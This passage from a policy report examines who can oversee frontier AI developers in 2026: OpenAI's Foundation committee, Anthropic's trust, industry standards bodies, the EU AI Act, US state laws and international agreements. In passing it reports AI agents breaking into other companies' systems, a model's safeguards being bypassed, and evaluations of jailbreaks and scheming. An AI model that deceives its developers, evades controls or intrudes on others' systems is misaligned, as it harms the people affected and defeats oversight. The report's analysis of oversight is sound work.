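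The review also found no public evidence that the Foundation has its own staff to watch the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but the Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was explaining why the nonprofit employs no safety researchers, but his description leaves out its power to halt the company's releases.

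Yet under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to employees, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Such rules rarely favour the overseer. A committee that wanted ten engineers to examine the March run could probably get them if the board backed it.

The problem is that in September every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company. The review criticised OpenAI for not yet naming the second Foundation-only director it had promised by late October, but on 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who co-invented a standard method for training models on human feedback. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think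 the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He will keep advising the US government but stay out of its work on OpenAI, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*.

Christiano's appointment brings the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of 11, which *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, calls the bare minimum. The other nine also sit on the company's board, so as Foundation directors they must judge whether a company they also direct is being careful enough. They take annual training on their separate duties, partly from the company's compliance chief. Some also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are notable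 customers. None of this proves that any of them would put revenue before safety, but a Foundation board that shares nine directors with the company will rarely make a decision the company doesn't expect.

### What OpenAI and the attorneys general did next

Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general appears to have answered the review in public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" by an internal advisory group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. "May be reviewed" is weaker than a right of approval. The wording is perhaps just loose, but OpenAI published the post two days after California sued it for inadequate oversight, when it had a strong reason to claim as much oversight as it could.

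California was already finding its information rights inadequate. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By his account, the subpoenas produced little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes the general picture and told the Associated Press that it has dealt constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, a state with a signed promise of timely information about OpenAI's operations could not get a full list of incidents even by subpoena, and quarterly meetings cannot replace the ability to inspect the files.

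California Attorney General Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Foundation, which oversees the company, must now defend itself against the charge that it helped endanger the public. That could make its directors more careful, since they can no longer treat safety failures as management's problem. But it could also bring the two boards closer together by giving them a shared legal defence and interest in keeping internal documents out of court.

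In May, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, had urged Bonta to go further and revisit the restructuring itself. He cannot cancel the memorandum alone, because ending it requires written consent from both sides. But he agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved his other rights. If the lawsuit or the trial evidence shows that OpenAI misled him in 2025, he may still be able to object.

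### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. In September 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds special Class T shares, which mainly give it the power to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it elects was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor the investors can replace them.

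The Trust has used its power to elect directors. It chose Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and its appointees became a majority of the board. All three are experienced executives, and Narasimhan's experience of running a heavily regulated drug company may help. But none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, and a trust that wanted directors to argue with Amodei about the March run on technical grounds might have chosen differently. There is no public sign that the Trust has removed a director.

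The trustees have weaker rights over individual decisions. Anthropic said in 2023 that they receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Its safety policy has also called for the board to consult them before changing it. Nothing Anthropic has published gives them the power to halt a training run or a release. If they oppose the March run, they have to persuade the directors they elected, who owe their duties to the company and don't take orders from the Trust.

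Most changes to the Trust need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without it. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included this failsafe in case it went wrong. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, but the 2023 announcement gave no figures. Without those figures and a breakdown of the voting shares, outsiders cannot tell whether three large shareholders could override the trustees or whether nearly all shareholders would have to agree.

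If Anthropic listed on a stock market, it would have to file its charter publicly, so investors could see at least part of the terms. Ownership would spread to thousands of holders, many of whom never vote, so a supermajority would probably become harder to assemble, which would protect the Trust. But if directors disappointed the market by delaying a model, the share price would fall immediately, and fund managers who had bought shares for growth would have little patience with a trust they had not chosen.

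A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, they can take a public benefit corporation to court for neglecting its public purpose only if they hold at least 2% of its shares. Once the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%, so a small charity with that stake could challenge Anthropic or OpenAI over safety. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to say whether the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force afterward.

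### Microsoft and the expert panel

Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024 in exchange for a capped share of future profits, but it did not get a seat on the nonprofit's board. It relied instead on its contract, which unusually excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition open to dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, $100 billion in profits. Even with this test, OpenAI's board could end much of what Microsoft had paid for by declaring that the company had reached AGI.

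In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had been reached. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its access to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. In their announcement, the companies did not explain who would choose the experts or how the panel would decide.

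OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to deny it, so neither could trust the other's judgement. Having an outside panel confirm the declaration removed the need for that trust, as long as both companies accepted the panel. But the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. That works for checking claims of success, which a developer is eager to make, but it would work badly for dangers, which a developer would rather not disclose. A safety panel would also need the right to open an inquiry itself or at another partner's request.

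The companies did not keep the arrangement for long. In April 2026 they rewrote their deal so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would be capped in total and run to 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. This removed most of what the panel's verdict would have decided. Microsoft evidently preferred a fixed date to a right that depended on experts agreeing about what AGI means.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Microsoft and OpenAI's expert panel |
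|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees | Not public |
| What it learns | The chair receives the company board's papers and attends its meetings | Notice of major corporate changes; consultation on safety policy | Not public |
| What it can block | Releases; perhaps training, under an unpublished contract | Nothing directly, as far as is public; it elects most directors | The contractual effects of declaring AGI |
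| Who can remove its members | The Foundation's board | No shareholder directly, though a supermajority can change the Trust | Not public |
| Whether it has used its power | Two formal requests for delay, by its chair's account | It has elected directors; no known removals | No known verification |

### Is it better to choose the directors or to review their decisions?

The case for letting an outside party appoint a director is that the director can influence decisions no contract mentions. OpenAI's 2025 undertakings dealt with halting releases, but the worst incident of the following year came from a test. A director who cares about safety could have objected to that test even though the undertakings didn't cover it. Directors also see the budget, the schedule and the chief executive's bonus, which all shape the March run long before anyone sends a plan for review.

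Dismissing a chief executive is a clumsy way to stop a single training run. OpenAI's old nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Executives may now doubt that any board would try it again, and if they do, the threat of dismissal will not make them postpone a run. Kolter's committee, by contrast, delayed models without a public fight. Overseers use small powers like this because doing so causes little conflict, and each use reminds management to leave time for the next review.

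For a single training run, the right to approve it in advance gives more influence than the right to choose directors, provided that work cannot begin until the holder answers. Over several years, the right to choose directors probably matters more, because appointments determine whether anyone is willing to say no. A committee of cautious people with modest powers will question the developer more closely than a committee of the chief executive's friends, who will approve its plans even if their contract lets them refuse.

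OpenAI's shared directors are a bigger weakness than any gap in the committee's powers. When the Foundation appoints the company's board, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are choosing a board they sit on. Anthropic better separates choosing the board from sitting on it, since its trustees have no stake in the company and choose their own successors, but they have no known power over a particular training run or release. A developer could combine the two approaches by having independent trustees choose a committee with its own staff and the right to approve large training runs. Management would object that such a committee could stop the company's main work without losing anything from the delay. The objection has some merit, but a committee that stood to lose from delay would have the same reason to hurry as the people it was supposed to check.

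## Can rival developers oversee one another?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay an OpenAI model, but it can't reduce the fear that Anthropic or Google will release theirs first. Rivals could reduce that fear by checking one another. They have shared some safety information, and six companies have signed an accord with President Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, and they now plan to found a standards body with Google. None of these steps yet lets one developer stop another's training run.

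### Why would competitors want this?

Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and now chairs it. In July he described developers as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He thought the technical risks could be solved, but only if the field gave itself more time.

Suppose two developers each plan a large training run for the first of March, and both would rather wait until June, when their monitoring will be better. Neither falls behind if both wait, but if only one does, the one that starts in March gains a three-month lead and perhaps many of its rival's customers. Each could therefore gain by promising to wait and then secretly starting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is to let each side see what the other is doing and to penalize cheating.

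Competitors are well placed to inspect each other's work. Governments and outside evaluators struggle because developers know much more than they do. An Anthropic engineer would understand most of what she saw at OpenAI, but she could also copy it. Rivals may also go easy on each other, since a company whose own agents have broken into other people's systems has little to gain from a public argument about which companies monitor their agents badly.

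### Shared warnings and the mutual tests of 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about exploitable flaws in models or safeguards, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If Google finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, for example, it can warn Anthropic before someone tries the same prompt on Claude.

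Such warnings help everyone and sharing them does the sender little harm, which is probably why rivals could agree to do it. But the Forum does not inspect its members or rule on their releases, and companies will not send warnings about problems they have not noticed or would rather not admit.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI called this a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

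PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own. Anthropic saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a willingness to help with misuse. Models from both companies had some trouble with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

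OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of conflicting ones from a user. They also tended to detect their own uncertainty and avoid false statements. They did less well against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its training. On tests for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, they did especially well or especially badly depending on the test.

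The exercise suggests that competitors can be fair to each other, since Anthropic published a result favorable to its main rival. But the companies had already released the tested models, so no launch depended on the findings, and both released newer models before the results appeared. The tests also covered how models behaved, while the failures of 2026 involved how companies contained and monitored their agents as much as how the models behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published a second round. In 2026 they turned instead to embedded evaluators and common standards.

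### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control over its own models, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The first layer is internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It must also prevent its models from hacking into other systems. In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.

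In the third layer, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is a narrow test, because a company could pass with controls designed to do very little. The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

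The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later. But they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

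An outside auditor who reports to a board committee is more oversight than some developers had before. But although the companies made the same promises, each checks only itself, and none of the four layers gives Google a right to see Meta's audit.

CNA (2026) reported that the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and accepted deadlines. Each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

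All these dates fall before the first of March, so a signatory planning a run for that day should already have an auditor and a committee. The accord does not require either of them to approve the run. Still, common deadlines make it easier to compare companies. If five of them name an auditor by New Year and the sixth does not, journalists and customers will notice, and the White House can ask why. This pressure is mild, and the companies can weaken it by hiring an undemanding auditor.

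### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan to create a standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of early December, the companies don't appear to have announced a launch.

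SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, decide which auditors are qualified, and define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members favoured this because they thought the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

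The three companies took as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates US stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and watches the markets for manipulation, all funded by its members' fees. Federal law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them.

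The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises FINRA. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also amend the rules itself and overturn penalties on appeal.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary at first; later, frontier models must pass a review to be deployed in the US | No reported duty to join |
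| Inspection | Examines firms and monitors trading | Reviews models up to 30 days before release | Sets standards for outside testers; may also test models itself |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None at launch |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not reported |

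SAFA would therefore start with FINRA's power to write rules but little of what makes brokers follow them. The companies had wanted federal oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House had told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved. That condition lets developers who don't want a regulator prevent one by withholding their agreement.

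Even Hassabis's stronger version would do little about the March run, because the body would review models shortly before release, after training has ended. He says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", but not who would decide this or what would happen to a developer that refused.

General principles are easier for rivals to agree on. On 4 December, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent executives to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles had convened the launch of AI principles. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

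### Would the penalties hurt?

FINRA's record shows that real powers do not guarantee strict enforcement. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though a consultancy that advises law firms on securities cases found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

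Fines of that size would hardly trouble a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. Expulsion is the penalty that matters, and it works on brokers because they cannot serve the public without belonging to FINRA. A developer expelled from a voluntary SAFA could keep selling its models. It would lose some reputation, and perhaps some customers if insurers or large buyers insisted on membership, but a developer that expected to be first to a much better model might accept those losses.

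Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, sees the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme. But Kahn quotes him as wanting "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, and reports that he called for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. A date for the change would help, because Hassabis's plan makes testing compulsory once it has proved "effective and robust", and companies that dislike the tests can keep arguing that it hasn't.

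### Would competition law allow it?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between US competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on rivals who agree to limit what they produce. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly postponed their training runs from March to June, they would be agreeing to delay better products. Customers could argue that they had paid more for worse models in the meantime.

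Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said in effect that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A sympathetic administration could decline to prosecute the AI companies, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue.

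The objection is much weaker against most of what SAFA would do. Competitors often set technical standards together, and warning a rival about a jailbreak does not restrict anyone's output. A standard can also slow companies down indirectly. If SAFA said that nobody should train above a certain size without a particular kind of monitoring, each company could decide for itself when it was ready. A court might still object if the standard looked like an excuse for delay.

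To check a joint pause, the companies would also need to know when their rivals planned to train and on how many chips, but competition lawyers usually tell companies not to exchange such plans. An independent auditor could collect the plans instead and tell each company only whether the others had kept their word.

An actual slowdown would be legally safest if a law permitted it or a public agency supervised it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone and wire links to a Texas broker, without giving him reasons or a hearing. The exchange lost in the Supreme Court, partly because the SEC had no power to review its action. The court left open whether it would have decided differently if an agency had had that power. Without a supervisor, SAFA would be in much the same position as the exchange.

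### Who would write the standards?

The largest companies would found SAFA, know most about the subject and probably pay most of the bills. They could use SAFA to put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Companies elsewhere have used even a fire-safety standard against competitors. In 1980, US makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to attend the meeting of the fire protection association that wrote the code, and won by four votes.

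Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have the most to fear from oversight by rivals. Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to correct a dangerous fault after release. OpenAI could update ChatGPT, but an open developer could not reach the copies already on other people's computers. Such a rule would have a good safety reason, but it would also remove some of the cheapest competition to the products of the developers who wrote it. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had adopted it for safety or to limit competition.

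Hassabis proposes to put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and to exempt models below the frontier. The exemption would protect most start-ups and universities, but a small company that reached the frontier would face the same tests as Google with far less money. The board would also choose and update the benchmarks that define the frontier, so it would decide who had to take the tests.

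The reported candidates for SAFA's posts show how hard it is to find experts without ties to the companies or their assessors. The working group considered Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Beth Barnes, the head of METR, as scientific advisers. Both have warned about the risks of AI, but Christiano would advise on standards for a company he helps to oversee, and Barnes would advise on the qualifications for auditors such as METR.

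Developers' money is easier to keep out of oversight than their expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist, compares industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders could pay for the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. A neutral funder would have to provide that money every year.

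### A public supervisor

Most of these objections weaken if a public agency can overrule the industry body. The agency could reject a standard that shut out open models, or if the companies had agreed on one that was easy to meet, order a stricter standard. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought a FINRA-like body had merit because he preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

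In July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering such a body under the SEC. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. But it was set up to police securities markets and would need to hire people who understand AI. The government's own AI centre is an apparently more suitable alternative, though its director resigned in July after about three months.

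The SEC was supervising FINRA when FINRA imposed the fines that Bennett considers too low. One reason supervision didn't prevent this may be that appeals mostly come from brokers who think FINRA has treated them too harshly, while an investor can't easily appeal against an inspection that never took place. The SEC can also bring its own cases against brokers, and an AI supervisor would need a similar power to open an inquiry and inspect a developer's files when SAFA had done nothing. If the supervisor could also order a developer to wait, a rival worried about the March run could bring it evidence.

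A supervised US body could set conditions for foreign models sold in the United States, including those of Chinese developers such as Moonshot. But the Council on Foreign Relations authors warn that allied governments may be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards. And Kahn notes that a state that builds a model for its own army has no need to sell it in the United States and could ignore the body.

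## How do governments divide authority over frontier AI?

No single public agency could supervise a body such as SAFA everywhere its members do business, but several authorities already have some of the necessary powers. The European Commission can fine a developer, California can demand reports from it, and the US federal government has shown that it can force a model offline, while most other governments can only make requests.

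### How a suspicion becomes a fine in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves most AI products to national authorities, but only the Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

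The Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission selects. If the panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at European level, such as one of these models helping people break into hospital computers, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Office may then open a case, but the panel cannot require it to.

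The Office can begin with an informal discussion, or the Commission can formally request documents and information. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model, request access to the source code and appoint outside experts to help. OpenAI's assessors have to negotiate for access, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses it.

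If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Act lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

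The member states follow this work through the AI Board, where each has one representative. The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert and consult it before evaluating a model. The Board can give an opinion on the alert, but it cannot open or close a case or set a fine. It also has no power like that of the European Central Bank's Governing Council to object to a draft decision on a bank. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

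So the member states have only a limited say in enforcing their own law. This makes sense because a government might be tempted to protect a national champion, as France might with the developer Mistral. But if the Commission itself is timid, perhaps because it fears a trade dispute with Washington, all twenty-seven governments could agree that a model was dangerous and still have little legal means of making the Commission act.

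Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models already on sale when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a forced withdrawal. Four months is a short time for a procedure with this many steps, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence about whether the powers work.

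Incident reporting also has a gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits finished AI systems better than the models behind them, and that an incident without physical damage may not trigger a duty to report. The Commission's guidelines address this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. That would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, although a court could reject the Commission's reading.

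The Commission might learn of the training run planned for the first of March before it starts. A developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the computing threshold, and companies usually know this from their plans. But the Commission has no right to refuse permission. Its powers to restrict, withdraw and recall apply to models on the market, and nobody has tested whether it could use its power to demand risk reduction against a run in progress. It has even less basis to act if the developer keeps the finished model out of Europe or uses it only inside the company.

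### Three American states and one White House

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This last duty matters because the summer's worst failures happened before release.

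California's SB 53 defines a critical incident more narrowly than the name suggests. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Agents that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might therefore fall outside the reporting duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of those choices is how broadly officials read this definition.

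New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has chosen yearly audits. New York, Illinois and California therefore have different powers over the same few companies, and these powers reinforce one another. A developer that has reported an incident to New York within three days will find it awkward to wait two weeks before telling California. If an Illinois audit contradicts the framework a developer published in California, California's attorney general will have initial evidence for a case.

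None of the three levers stops a training run. The penalties are also small. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a frontier developer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI probably worries the company more than any SB 53 fine.

The federal government has blocked models, even though its formal arrangements are a voluntary process under an executive order and the White House Accord. In June 2026, a government directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had got past their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according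 to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

This was effectively a veto, and it worked within days. But it had no published standard for what would trigger it, no clear way to review the evidence, and no role for allies. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, notes that the Commerce Department then cleared Anthropic's most capable model for about a hundred American institutions, and that European officials publicly complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Such a power also depends on the president's mood, and an administration that dislikes regulation may never use it again.

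Congress could replace the current ad hoc arrangements with a law. OpenAI wants one, and its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a national framework that builds on the state laws and makes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main federal institution for frontier safety. The effect of a federal law would depend largely on whether it added to the state laws or replaced them, because a weak replacement would leave outsiders with fewer rights than they have now.

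The elections of November 2026 improved a bill's chances, but probably not by enough. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks they could get them. To override a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures such as mandatory incident reports to Congress, protection for whistleblowers and tighter security for model weights. These measures would create information rights or guard against theft, but would not give anyone a say over the March run.

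### What the international agreements of 2026 allow

Countries without a frontier developer have the least influence over frontier AI but are still exposed to much of the risk. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for companies to test frontier models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them. The signatories, who included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

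More than 30 countries now back the statement, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. That makes it a better measure of demand, but the two countries with the leading developers have still not signed. New signatures also do not change OpenAI's duties.

Some of the companies signed the Paris declaration of 9 November. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list. The EU has the clearest legal power over these models of any public authority. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that it had no official representative at the talks, though Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part.

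ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers promised to admit qualified independent experts and to have a way to interrupt their own models. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help an engineer who doubts that the evaluator her employer chose will protect her.

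The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He may be too pessimistic about the repository. If Anthropic publishes its results in the common format and a competitor doesn't, anyone can see the omission, though each signatory still decides what counts as sensitive.

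The third arrangement is between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what it calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. China was vaguer and spoke of continuing to talk and keeping AI under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares these steps to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary ways for rivals to reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

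| | Statement of 22 September | Paris declaration | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 21 countries and the Commission at first; later more than 30 countries | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups at first | The two governments |
| Who would be told what | Governments would exchange reports of serious incidents | The public would see non-sensitive test results; signatories would warn one another of serious incidents | Each government would hear from the other about incidents |
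| Who checks | Outside experts; perhaps a new UN body | Qualified independent experts, whom developers admit | Nobody |
| Who can block a training run or release | Nobody | Nobody, apart from the developer itself | Nobody |

The US–China channel has the fewest participants and the least detailed text, but it may do the most good in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. A phone call could help, but only if Washington knew what had happened, and it might take weeks to learn that from the company.

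In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Trump had told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI.

### Inspectors without the keys

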